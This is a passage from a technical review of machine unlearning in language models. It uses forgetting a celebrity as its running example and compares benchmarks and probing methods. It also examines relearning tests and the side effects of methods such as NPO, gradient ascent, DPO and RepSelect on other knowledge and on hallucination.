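Other methods also lowered text scores. SCRUB, which trains the model to diverge from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set, lowered Qwen's multiple-choice scores to 3.07 with pictures and 41.22 in text. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set lowered them to 13.91 and 31.10, but the picture score for concepts the model was meant to keep also fell, from 86.69 to 56.70.

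### Describing the person instead

A text question can leave out the name too. If unlearning mainly disrupts what the model does with the words "Stephen King", a description of him might still bring back the facts. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, November 2026) tested this idea with real people from technology, tennis and film. Each question gives one fact about "the subject" and asks which of several other facts is about the same person.

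The benchmark went through three versions to remove clues. The first hid only the names, so models could use pronouns to rule out options. The second replaced the pronouns and took the wrong options from people of roughly the same era, but phrases such as "Best Actress" still revealed the subject's gender. In the third, all the options concern people of the same gender. Over the three versions, Qwen3-8B's score on famous actors fell from 57% to 48% and then to 44%, although the model had not undergone any unlearning. Clues alone can therefore raise a score by more than ten points, which is as large as many of the differences between unlearning methods.

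In their main unlearning experiment, Maharjan and Liu trained Qwen3-8B to forget Elon Musk, using 300 question-answer pairs. After NPO with an added term to protect other knowledge, the model's ROUGE score on direct questions fell from 0.311 to 0.112. But it still correctly answered 64.9% of the questions that didn't name him, well above the 25% or less expected from guessing. The original model's score on these questions was 100%, because Maharjan and Liu used only those it had answered correctly while naming Musk in its reasoning.

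On the same kind of question about people and things related to Musk, the score had fallen to 75.8%. The model therefore did only 11 points worse on Musk himself than on knowledge it was supposed to keep, so much of the apparent forgetting was probably general damage. Gradient ascent is a less convincing example of hidden knowledge, because its ROUGE score on direct questions had dropped only to 0.272, which left little forgetting for the other questions to undo.

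Failure on a question that doesn't name the person is hard to interpret, because a model may fail it without having unlearned anything. GPT-5.4, with no unlearning, answered 77.6% of the questions about little-known actors when given the name and 56.9% without it. Such questions can reveal knowledge that survived unlearning, but assessing forgetting requires a comparison with the original model.

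### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the Musk experiment, Maharjan and Liu counted how often his name appeared in those steps when the question didn't mention it. After unlearning with NPO, the name appeared for 92.2% of the questions. In one example, the question describes the Hyperloop, a proposed transport system, and the model works out that the subject is Musk before choosing the option about his company Neuralink. During training, the score on direct questions collapsed almost at once, but the model kept naming Musk in nearly 100% of its reasoning until the model itself began to break down.

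The reasoning named the target in 74.0% of cases for famous people from tennis and 76.7% for those from film. For little-known people, it never named the target, but the model still answered 60% to 90% of the questions correctly. Searching the reasoning for the name would have missed whatever knowledge those answers relied on.

The count also includes cases where the model mentions Musk only to reject him. To test whether naming the subject helps the model answer, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and told it not to mention the subject's name while thinking. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. They call this direct causal evidence, which seems too strong. Because they chose only questions the model had already answered correctly, its accuracy could only stay the same or fall on a second try. They also report no comparison with an equally awkward instruction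 unrelated to names.

A second language model can read the reasoning instead. The judge in *CiPO* (2026) scores from 0 to 1 how far the reasoning retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten answer. It could catch a phrase such as "the founder of SpaceX", which a search for Musk's name would miss. But a judge that already knows the answer may also score reasoning as hinting at it when the reasoning only repeats the question.

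*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) uses invented people to study how such measurements can mislead. It also reviews experiments from 2025, including R-TOFU, a version of TOFU for reasoning models. In those experiments, unlearning that trained only on final answers left a lot of the forgotten material in the reasoning, so this leakage isn't limited to Musk or to one model.

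### Questions that need two steps

A model that fails to state a fact might still use it to answer another question. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built questions in six logical forms from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and from the Harry Potter books. One question asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. To answer it step by step, the model has to recall that he was a French citizen and that France is in Europe.

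The results depend heavily on the question's form and the unlearning method. After NPO, Llama 3.1 8B lost 71.9% of its original accuracy on single-step questions and 60.6% on chains like the one above, but only 31.4% on questions answerable by eliminating alternatives. After RMU, it lost 22.0% on single-step questions and 81.3% on elimination questions. No form was the most revealing for every method. The scores aren't specific to real people.

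The answers to many of these questions are also easy to guess. There are only a few continents, and a model that wrongly identified Louis Joseph as Belgian would still answer Europe. Similarly, Qian and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model could no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name his country's continent. That answer is weak evidence that the model retained the nationality. A better question is which Canadian rock band shares a surname with Stephen King's pseudonym. A model that answers Bachman-Turner Overdrive has very probably used the name Bachman.

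A removed fact can sometimes be inferred from others the model still holds. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) looks for such related facts about real individuals. In one example, the fact to forget is that Emad Hamdy was born in the city of Sohag. The model still associates his birth with Sohag Governorate and assigns very high confidence to the relation between the governorate and the city, so another language model judges that the birthplace can be inferred. The inference isn't certain, since people are also born elsewhere in the governorate, but it shows why removal can fail even when the original fact is gone. To prevent the inference, a developer would have to remove the related fact as well.

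### Asking in another language

RWKU's translated questions, in French, German and Spanish, were not among the four forms that worked best. This is only mildly reassuring, because all three languages are close to English and spell "Stephen King" the same way. Japanese and Hindi write his name in other scripts, so unlearning tied to the English spelling might carry over less well.

Experiments on other material are consistent with this concern. Forgetting often carries over between closely related languages but can be much weaker across distant languages or different scripts, according to *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026). The widest test, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), covers 174 combinations of language and script. Fewer than 20% of the routes through another language were blocked as effectively as the route through the language used for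 unlearning.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), however, reports that unlearning transfers substantially between languages, even from a language the model handles poorly to one it handles well. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), unlearning in French affected English more than unlearning in English affected French. This is inconvenient for developers, who would most naturally unlearn in English. These experiments differ in their facts, methods and scoring, so they don't give a single rate at which a model would still reveal facts about a celebrity when asked in another language. But they show that testing only in English is inadequate for a model that people use in many languages.

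### A minimal test

Recent experiments on RWKU report different types of probes. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses only direct questions, while *RepSelect* (2026) reports robustness only on fill-in-the-blank questions. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports fill-in-the-blank, direct and adversarial questions separately. Separate reporting is better because rejection tuning would look like the best parameter-changing method in a test with only direct questions and the worst in a test with only fill-in-the-blank questions.

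A minimal test should include four questions about each fact: a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank question, a multiple-choice question and one that describes the person without the name. The fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions can reveal knowledge that the model has but refuses to give, and the description can reveal knowledge that the model no longer produces when given the name. Testers could save role play, background hints and worked examples for a longer test, since Jin and colleagues did not find them among the most effective forms. An affirmative suffix takes almost no effort to add and is worth including for models that refuse to answer.

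The tester should ask about the same facts in every question format, which RWKU doesn't ensure, and put the same questions to the original model. Multiple-choice options should be similar enough that general knowledge can't rule them out. Some facts should be as hard to guess as Stephen King's pen name, Richard Bachman. If the model is a reasoning model, the tester should also read its reasoning. If it accepts images, the tester should ask about each fact once with the person's picture and once with their name. If it is multilingual, the tester should include at least one language that uses a different script.

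Even a model that fails all of these questions may still hold the facts. Finding out requires measuring its probabilities or briefly retraining it.

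## Are the facts gone from the model's weights?

If a model no longer gives Stephen King's pen name, its weights (parameters) may no longer contain the fact, which is called erasure, or they may still contain it, which is called suppression. Suppression isn't enough if a company publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, because further training can bring suppressed facts back.

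Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure with a thought experiment. Suppose the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948, and a model had learned that year instead. If unlearning erases the founding year, it should produce the same weights in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

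where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning process. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If both years are equally likely, weights that settle the question share 1 bit of information with the answer, and weights that leave it completely open share 0.

This definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, and it may be too strict for a celebrity. The 1987 film *The Running Man* credits its story to a novel by Richard Bachman. A model that has learned the film's credits would have different weights if King had chosen another pen name, so it would fail the definition even if it no longer connected Bachman with King. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require full removal, but they still prefer it as a goal because it is very hard to check that suppressed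 information can't be recovered.

### What probabilities can show

A model's answer is only one of many it could have given. Suppose a model is asked for King's pen name and gives "I don't know" a probability of 60% and "Richard Bachman" 30%. It will usually say that it doesn't know, but a model with no information about King would have no basis for favouring Bachman over thousands of other names. The 30% is therefore good evidence that some of the knowledge remains.

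A low probability is weaker evidence of erasure, because gradient ascent and NPO directly train the model to make certain words less likely and can do so without removing the underlying information. Probabilities can also be inconsistent with the model's written answers, especially for facts that appear often in the training text.

Membership inference applies the same idea to whole passages. The simplest version treats a low loss, or negative log-likelihood, as a sign that the model trained on the passage. Jin and colleagues include four versions in RWKU but mainly report this one. They measured the loss on passages about each target and on unrelated passages. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with the score on all of the target's probes for comparison:

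| Method | Loss: target | Loss: unrelated text | Ratio | Target probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 226.7 | 230.4 | 0.98 | 79.6 |
| Rejection tuning | 222.7 | 226.6 | 0.98 | 33.1 |
| NPO | 278.9 | 263.2 | 1.06 | 26.2 |
| Gradient ascent on self-written text | 258.6 | 231.0 | 1.12 | 41.9 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia, with LoRA | 879.5 | 665.1 | 1.32 | 68.2 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia | 1,640.9 | 766.2 | 2.14 | 41.4 |

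Rejection tuning barely changed the loss on text about the person or on unrelated text. Both fell by about 4, so the model still predicted text about the person as well as before, even though it refused many questions about them. NPO raised the loss on text about the person by 52, but it also raised the loss on unrelated text by 33, so most of the increase wasn't specific to the person.

Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text had the opposite problem. Jin and colleagues want the loss to be much higher on the target than on unrelated text, but here it rose to about seven times its original value. If a typical token had a probability of one in ten before, it would now have a probability of about one in 17 million. A model that had never read about King would give low probabilities to his book titles and birthplace, but it would still predict ordinary words such as "born" and "the" quite well. A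 loss this high therefore shows that the developer has removed the person. Anyone who can measure the model's probabilities could compare passages about many celebrities and identify the removed person by the abnormal loss.

Membership inference has a more basic weakness on large models, which often train on a document only once or a few times. That training may hardly change the model's loss on the document, and the loss can depend much more on how predictable the writing is. Fame makes this worse, because a model trained on hundreds of articles about King can predict a new one well. A low loss then shows that the model has learned about King, but not that it trained on that article.

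As Deeb and Roger point out, these tests also estimate whether a text was in the training data, not whether the model knows a particular fact. The table shows that these can differ widely. After gradient ascent with LoRA on Wikipedia text, the loss on the target nearly quadrupled, but the model still scored 68.2 on the probes. After NPO, the loss rose by only 23%, but the score fell to 26.2. Phi-3 Mini showed the same pattern. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia tripled its loss on the target, while self-written text raised the loss by less than 50% but removed far more of the tested facts.

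### Retraining on some of the facts

A relearning test checks whether the facts are still in the weights. Suppose someone has applied an unlearning method to 100 facts that nobody could guess from one another. A tester briefly retrains the model on 50 of them and then asks about the other 50. If the model can now answer, it can't have learned the answers from the retraining, so the method must have suppressed those facts without removing them from the weights.

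Older relearning tests often counted how many training steps or examples a model needed before it could answer again. Deeb and Roger saw no reliable way to interpret that number, because nobody knows how many steps would distinguish a hidden fact from a missing one. In October 2024, they tested whether retraining a model on some facts restored others.

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and questions about dangerous biology and computer security. Each set had five parts of 157 questions. After unlearning all five parts, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They used plain sentences for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test, so that success wouldn't depend on one format.

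The three unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set each method's strength so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

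on the held-out questions. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the information had only been hidden.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much was recovered, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 70%. With four options, random guessing would give a score of 25%, which would already count as 31% recovery. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the recovery rate to about 83%. Deeb and Roger also reported the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, which may inflate the rate a little more, but neither correction changes the conclusion.

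Stronger unlearning seriously damaged the model without removing the facts it targeted. In the test on event dates, RMU was made strong enough that accuracy on material the model should keep fell to 25%, about what guessing would give. Retraining still brought back many of the dates.

### Recovering facts or teaching them again?

If a model correctly answers questions about the held-out facts after retraining, it must have had those facts already, unless the retraining revealed them or made them easier to guess. This is true even if the retraining only taught the model to answer questions again.

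Deeb and Roger tested this with random birth years for randomly generated names, so one person's year reveals nothing about another's. When they gave the usual retraining to a model that had never learned any of the years, its best score on the held-out people was 31.2%, which means the retraining taught it little or nothing about them. Using the original model as the baseline in the recovery rate also helps, because any general improvement at answering multiple-choice questions should benefit both models.

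The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods when Llama 3 had first learned the random birth years through fine-tuning. This makes the 88% more convincing, since high scores after retraining evidently depend on what the unlearning did.

They also checked that the test could detect facts they knew were there. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the years by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the frozen layers. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

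Further evidence comes from retraining models on unrelated data. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU, a method from Yao and colleagues, on dangerous knowledge. Retraining almost completely restored the models' earlier performance, even though the unrelated data can't have taught them the missing answers.

Sometimes a prompt can recover the answers without retraining. In a biology experiment in *RepSelect*, the unlearning method NPO reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 49.5% to 13.9%. When the researchers put five solved questions about other biology facts before each test question, accuracy rose to 51.1%, about the same as the original model's under the same conditions. The prompt didn't change the weights, so the model must still have had most of the answers.

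These controls are harder to apply to a celebrity, because facts about one person are related. A model retrained on the publication dates of five King novels could guess the decade of a sixth, and retraining it on the fact that he grew up in Maine would help it guess where his books are set. Every general-purpose model has been trained on text about King, so a tester can't repeat the birth-year control with him. The tester could partly make up for this by choosing someone who became famous after the model's training ended, training the model on half of the facts about that person, and seeing how many of the others it then got right. That would give a rough idea of how many facts about a celebrity a model can infer without having learned them before.

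### RepSelect and ten famous people

*RepSelect* (June 2026) includes a relearning test on real celebrities. It also introduces a method meant to pass such tests, based on an explanation of why other methods fail.

When a layer processes text on a subject, its activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For text about dangerous biology, the researchers found that the directions with the most variation corresponded to common words such as "the" and to broad topics such as viruses and outbreaks. Harmless text uses these directions too. Specific details, such as a technique for one virus strain, appeared in directions with little variation.

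In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on the biology text put 34% of its weight change into the 50 directions with the most variation. Existing unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of theirs there. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning undoes unlearning so easily because both mostly change the same directions. The researchers' own method put only about 6% of its change into those 50 directions.

It first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set, so that the model produces the unwanted material more readily. With the adapter in place, it calculates the change that gradient ascent would make over the whole forget set, but doesn't apply it yet. This change is built from activations and gradients, and the method shrinks the most prominent directions in both. For an activation $a$, the result is

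$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is one of the $k$ most prominent directions, $\lambda_i$ measures how prominent it is, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of these values. The default is $k = 512$. If a direction's value is 100 times the smallest, only 1% of the activation in that direction remains. The method then changes the weights once, using what is left, and discards the adapter. It alters only the model's MLP layers, which researchers think store much of its factual knowledge, and needs no retain set.

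For the celebrity test, the researchers took the first ten people in RWKU and unlearned all of them together, using 801 passages. They then retrained the model on a random 400 of those passages for ten rounds. After each round, they measured the probability of the correct answers to 164 fill-in-the-blank questions about the ten people, and they kept the highest result. The other methods could also use 658 passages about the next ten people as a retain set. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on ordinary encyclopedia text had changed by more than a small fixed amount.

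The paper charts the RWKU scores but doesn't print the values before and after relearning. It reports that, on all three models tested, the method lowered the final probability at least four times as much as the best of five competing methods. Across all the models and datasets, some of which covered dangerous knowledge and unwanted behaviour, the reduction was 4 to 40 times as large. But four times a small reduction may still leave a fact quite likely, so this doesn't show that the facts about the ten people were gone.

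The printed results for biology on Llama 3.1 8B show how such a multiple can arise. These are the average probabilities of the correct answers:

| Model | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

NPO had removed very little before the relearning, because the limit on side effects kept it mild. The comparison therefore tests how much a method can remove without disturbing the model at least as much as how well the removal lasts. RepSelect did well at both, and relearning restored only about an eighth of what it had removed. But the model's written answers had changed less than the probabilities suggest. When it wrote freely after relearning, its answers still contained 16.9% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 28.3% for the original model.

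The temporary adapter also mattered for the celebrities. Leaving it out reduced the improvement on RWKU and the two behaviour datasets by between 14% and 66%. The researchers explain that harmful behaviour is mostly dormant and must be brought out before the method can target it. This explanation makes sense for behaviour, but it is less clear why it would apply to famous people, since the models already state facts about them readily.

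The celebrity test has a weakness that Deeb and Roger's design avoids. The researchers separated the relearning questions from the test questions for biology, but for RWKU they split the passages at random and describe no check that the 400 passages leave out the answers to the 164 questions. Both halves of the split are about the same ten people, so some facts probably appear in both. If the model answers a question correctly after relearning, it may have recovered the fact or learned it again from the passages. This makes the test harder for every method, so RepSelect's advantage is still meaningful, but the results can't show how much of the remaining knowledge was suppressed.

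A model may also score low after relearning because retraining failed to restore facts that its weights still contain. Deeb and Roger warn that this can happen when the facts are hidden in separate parts of the model. The concern is particularly relevant to RepSelect, which deliberately makes its changes where ordinary fine-tuning has little effect. The RepSelect paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, fine-tuning on similar text would overlap only slightly with those changes. But this doesn't establish that the facts are gone, because a different kind of training might still restore them.

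The researchers used the biology questions to test whether the facts had been erased or only suppressed. When they retrained the model only along directions outside the 512 most prominent ones, the probability of the correct answers rose from 2.0% to only 2.7%, less than with ordinary relearning. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text left it at 2.0%. These results suggest that the biology facts were erased, but the researchers didn't run the same checks on the ten celebrities.

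## How much other knowledge and ability is lost?

A model that has forgotten Stephen King may also have lost related facts (neighbour knowledge), such as who directed *The Shining*. It may have become worse at unrelated tasks, such as exam questions and reasoning. It may also write less truthfully or less fluently. RWKU tests for all three kinds of loss, and a method that looks harmless on one test can show serious damage on another.

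### The price in neighbour knowledge

Most methods lower the neighbour score along with the target score, so a fair comparison has to consider both. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, do this with a ratio they call the retain cost:

$$C_r = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the drop in the target score and $\Delta_r$ is the drop in the score on facts the model should keep. A perfectly selective method would have a cost of 0. At a cost of 1, the model loses as many points on its neighbour knowledge as on the target. The same calculation for Jin and colleagues' 2024 results on Llama 3 8B, which started at 79.6 on the targets and 90.7 on their neighbours, gives these costs:

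| Method | Target: points lost | Neighbours: points lost | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.7 | 11.7 | 0.31 |
| NPO | 53.4 | 18.1 | 0.34 |
| Rejection tuning | 46.5 | 23.3 | 0.50 |
| Instruction | 66.8 | 35.0 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 37.7 | 35.5 | 0.94 |
| Activation steering | 44.8 | 48.1 | 1.07 |

NPO removed much more of the targeted knowledge than gradient ascent, with almost the same collateral damage per point removed. DPO, which trains the model to prefer an invented biography, removed exactly as much as gradient ascent but did three times the damage to neighbour knowledge.

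Similar losses can have different causes. Deleting the instruction immediately restores the 35 points lost to it. After rejection tuning, the score on direct questions about neighbours fell from 85.3 to 45.6, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 95.6 to 86.9, mostly because the model had started refusing direct questions about them. NPO lowered the two scores by 15 and 20 points, which looks more like a real loss of knowledge.

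A second set of experiments gave fairly similar results. When Ye and colleagues ran the same kinds of training on Llama 3 with LoRA, the losses of other knowledge and ability were 0.28 for gradient ascent, 0.33 for NPO, 0.44 for rejection tuning and 0.92 for DPO with invented biographies. The order of the first three is less certain on other models, since their losses were all between 0.45 and 0.51 on Mistral 7B. The loss for DPO with invented biographies was again much higher there, at 0.91. On Phi-3 Mini, Jin and colleagues' scores give losses of 0.25 for NPO, 0.27 for gradient ascent and 0.72 for DPO.

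The ratio is a limited measure because it can change for the same method as training continues. If the model ended up producing gibberish, both scores would be close to zero and the ratio would be around 1, no matter how selective the method had been earlier.

### What the ability tests measure

RWKU borrows five existing tests for everything beyond the neighbours. After removing a person, the experimenter runs a sample of each:

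| Test | What the model has to do | Score | Questions per person removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose the right answer to exam questions from many subjects | Accuracy | 171 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reason step by step through 27 kinds of problem | Exact matches | 81 |
| TruthfulQA | Choose the true answer where a common misconception is tempting | Accuracy | 50 |
| TriviaQA | Write short answers to trivia questions | F1 | 100 |
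| AlpacaEval | Reply to ordinary instructions | Entropy of the text | 50 |

The entropy score measures how varied the model's writing is. For all the word pairs in a text, it is

$$H = -\sum_g f(g)\log f(g)$$

where $f(g)$ is the share of the pairs that are the pair $g$. Jin and colleagues calculate it for pairs and for groups of three words, and take a weighted average. A reply that repeats a single word has an entropy of zero. But a reply made of random words would have a very high one, so the test detects repetition and misses other kinds of nonsense.

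The results for Llama 3 were as follows:

| Method | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 | 53.5 | 705.8 |
| Instruction | 63.6 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 705.0 |
| Activation steering | 64.8 | 26.3 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 703.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.9 | 42.0 | 35.9 | 52.5 | 705.1 |
| NPO | 64.8 | 41.5 | 34.9 | 41.2 | 712.2 |
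| DPO | 64.1 | 42.0 | 31.5 | 25.8 | 725.9 |
| Rejection tuning | 65.4 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 59.3 | 588.1 |

MMLU scores fell by at most 2.1 points across all six methods, but TriviaQA scores fell by 12 points after NPO, 28 after DPO and 36 under steering. On MMLU alone, all six methods would seem to have almost no side effects.

Rejection tuning seems to have improved the model's knowledge of trivia, although refusing questions about one celebrity can't have taught it any. The scoring may explain this. F1 combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, so extra words lower it. If the reference is "Frank Darabont", that answer alone scores 1, while "The film was directed by Frank Darabont" scores 0.44. A model trained on short refusals may answer more briefly, which would raise its F1 and lower its entropy.

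For the same reason, TriviaQA scores are hard to compare between experiments, so only the change within one experiment means much. Before unlearning, Phi-3 Mini scored 15.1 in Jin and colleagues' tests and 36.9 in Zaradoukas and colleagues' tests.

### Why a stable MMLU score can hide lost facts

MMLU compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and counts the most likely one as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Suppose the right option had a probability of 0.9 before unlearning. Afterwards it has 0.002, the three wrong options have 0.001 each, and nearly all the rest goes to meaningless tokens. MMLU would still mark the question as correct, even though the model would produce gibberish if someone asked it the question.

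A model can keep most of its MMLU score even when its replies to ordinary instructions become much worse. When Singh and colleagues used gradient ascent on Phi-3 Mini, its MMLU score fell from 63.4 to 57.2, but its win rate against the original model was only 0.01. A win rate of 0.5 would mean that a judge found the two models' replies to ordinary instructions equally good. In a separate experiment on historical events, a variant of NPO called SimNPO lowered Llama 3.2 3B's MMLU score by only 1.9 points, but the win rate was 0.10 and the entropy of the replies fell from 637 to 101. Singh and colleagues report MMLU for comparison with older work but advise against using it to judge whether a model is still useful.

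MMLU also has a high floor, because guessing among its four options gives 25%. Llama 2's original score of 42.4 in *From Anchors to Supervision* therefore suggests that it could answer only about 23% of the questions without guessing, so it had little of the tested knowledge to lose. After NPO cut its TriviaQA score by more than half, its MMLU score was still 41.2.

The subject matter probably contributes too. MMLU covers school and university subjects, whereas TriviaQA has questions such as which flight went down in the Hudson River. Facts like that are closer to what a model knows about celebrities.

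In the same experiment with Llama 2, the TruthfulQA score rose from 28.8 to 33.0. Training that weakens facts may also weaken popular misconceptions, and models score higher on this test when they don't choose those misconceptions. The increase is therefore not evidence that the model became more honest.

### Teaching the model false biographies

DPO's low TriviaQA score could mean that the model lost facts it needed for the questions, or that it learned to make things up. Jin and colleagues favoured the second explanation, because DPO rewards the model for inventing a biography. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues investigated this for a family of methods they call counterfactual tuning.

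They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to forget people from RWKU with seven methods. Two of them, gradient ascent and NPO, make the true text less likely. Another two teach refusals, through rejection tuning or a version of DPO that prefers a refusal to the truth. The other three teach false facts:

- plain fine-tuning on invented passages about the person
- DPO with invented passages as the preferred text
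- AltPO, which works like DPO on question-answer pairs and uses several alternative answers

To see whether the damage spread to other subjects, Ye and colleagues used HaluEval, a collection of general questions with both sound and made-up replies. The last two columns give the percentage of results free of hallucination, meaning invented content:

| Method | Retain cost: Llama 3 | Retain cost: Mistral | HaluEval: Llama 3 | HaluEval: Mistral |
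|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 70.8 | 81.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 65.7 | 77.2 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Rejection tuning | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.54 | 0.58 | 91.8 | 71.5 |
| AltPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 45.4 | 56.6 |
| DPO with invented passages | 0.92 | 0.91 | 44.9 | 33.5 |
| Fine-tuning on invented passages | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38.2 | 70.6 |

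All three methods that teach false facts made hallucination worse on both models, by between 11 and 48 percentage points, compared with 5 points or less for gradient ascent and NPO. This is a serious drawback for a model that people use for other things, because a user who asks about chemistry or history can't know that someone once trained the model on false facts about a novelist.

The division between families is less clean than Ye and colleagues suggest. On Mistral, DPO with refusals lost 10.4 points, nearly as many as fine-tuning on invented passages. Its large gain on Llama 3 is probably misleading, since Ye and colleagues think HaluEval favours models that refuse too often. The test also doesn't fully separate a habit of inventing things from ordinary forgetting, because their definition of the effect counts any increase in wrong answers on unrelated questions. On Llama 3, the three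 methods that teach false facts also did the most damage to the knowledge the models should have kept. Still, losses of 25 points or more in five of the six cases make it hard to recommend any of these methods for real people.

### Would consistent lies do less damage?

Ye and colleagues attribute part of the loss of other knowledge to contradictions in the training text. When a model generates many fictional biographies of King independently, one may give his birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Each pushes the parameters in a different direction, so the training disturbs a lot of other knowledge without teaching the model a consistent answer.

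They measured this by comparing the gradients for pairs of passages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they oppose each other. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages had a negative similarity, compared with nearly half of pairs of independently invented passages.

Their remedy starts with a list of the person's attributes, such as birth date, birthplace, education and family. A language model changes all of them together so they stay consistent, then writes 500 passages from the false profile. A program checks every passage against the profile, and any that fail are rewritten. The average similarity between gradients rose to 0.694, and almost no negative values remained. Passages written from a single profile may also have more similar wording, which could account for some of that rise.

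Ye and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on mixtures of the two kinds of text. The retain costs below use the original model's scores of 92.3 on the targets and 92.1 on the other facts:

| Share of consistent text | Target score | Score on facts to keep | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.8 | 57.2 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 50.2 | 57.7 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 50.9 | 63.4 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 37.6 | 56.6 | 0.65 |

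Completely consistent text removed 11 more points of target knowledge while doing about the same damage to other knowledge. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of contradictory text spoils the result. This holds for the target score, but the mixture with 10% contradictory text kept the most other knowledge and did nearly as little damage per point of target knowledge removed.

The improvement is also modest. At 0.65, the damage to other knowledge and ability is still about twice that of NPO or gradient ascent. The damage from fine-tuning on contradictory passages was 1.30 in the main experiment but only 0.80 here, so differences in the setup mattered more than the switch to consistent text. The TriviaQA score was slightly lower with consistent text, at 44.1 instead of 47.5.

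The remedy deals only with contradictions. Ye and colleagues report no HaluEval results for it, and there is little reason to expect it to reduce hallucination, since a consistent false biography still trains the model to state falsehoods. They consider excessive refusal the easier side effect to manage because a developer can partly correct it by training on unrelated questions. This seems right, although they didn't test how much this training helps.

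### Removing many people

A company that accepted removal requests would have to remove knowledge of more than one person. When Jin and colleagues tried removing knowledge of groups of people in 2024, rejection tuning was the only training method that worked well.

Singh and colleagues did better in 2025, with the help of a retain set about other celebrities. Their method trains the model to answer "No idea" about the targets while matching its original predictions on the retain set. Part of its advantage comes from a gentler start. If $q$ is the probability of the next word of the refusal, the push on the model's scores has size $2(1-q)$ in ordinary refusal training and

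$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

in theirs. When $q$ is 0.001, as it might be before training, these come to about 2 and 0.007. The retain set exerts no pull at that point, because the model hasn't changed yet, so a strong initial push can do damage that later training doesn't repair.

After this method had removed ten people from Phi-3 Mini, MMLU was 63.2, almost unchanged, and the win rate was 0.52, so neither measure showed much damage. But the model had lost about 30% of what it knew about neighbours, the people and things around its targets. Its accuracy on direct questions about them had fallen from 60.8% to 42.4%, and on fill-in-the-blank sentences from 59.6% to 40.8%. With twenty people removed, neighbour knowledge and response quality held up about as well as with ten, but the method removed less about the targets.

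Requests are more likely to arrive one after another than all together. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (October 2026) tests this with 20 people from RWKU, whom the researchers removed from Llama 3.2 3B in five successive groups of four. They also introduce a way to stop later removals from interfering with earlier ones. After each request, it stores the main directions in each layer's activations on the forgotten material, as the columns of a matrix $V$. It then strips those directions from every later update $G$:

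$$\tilde{G} = G\,(I - VV^{\top})$$

The updated layer therefore responds to the stored directions exactly as before. The researchers added this projection to several existing methods and measured utility, a combined score for facts about the 180 other people in RWKU and facts about the world. Utility was 0.497 before unlearning.

| Method | After 1 request | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
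|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.569 | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.004 | 0.366 |
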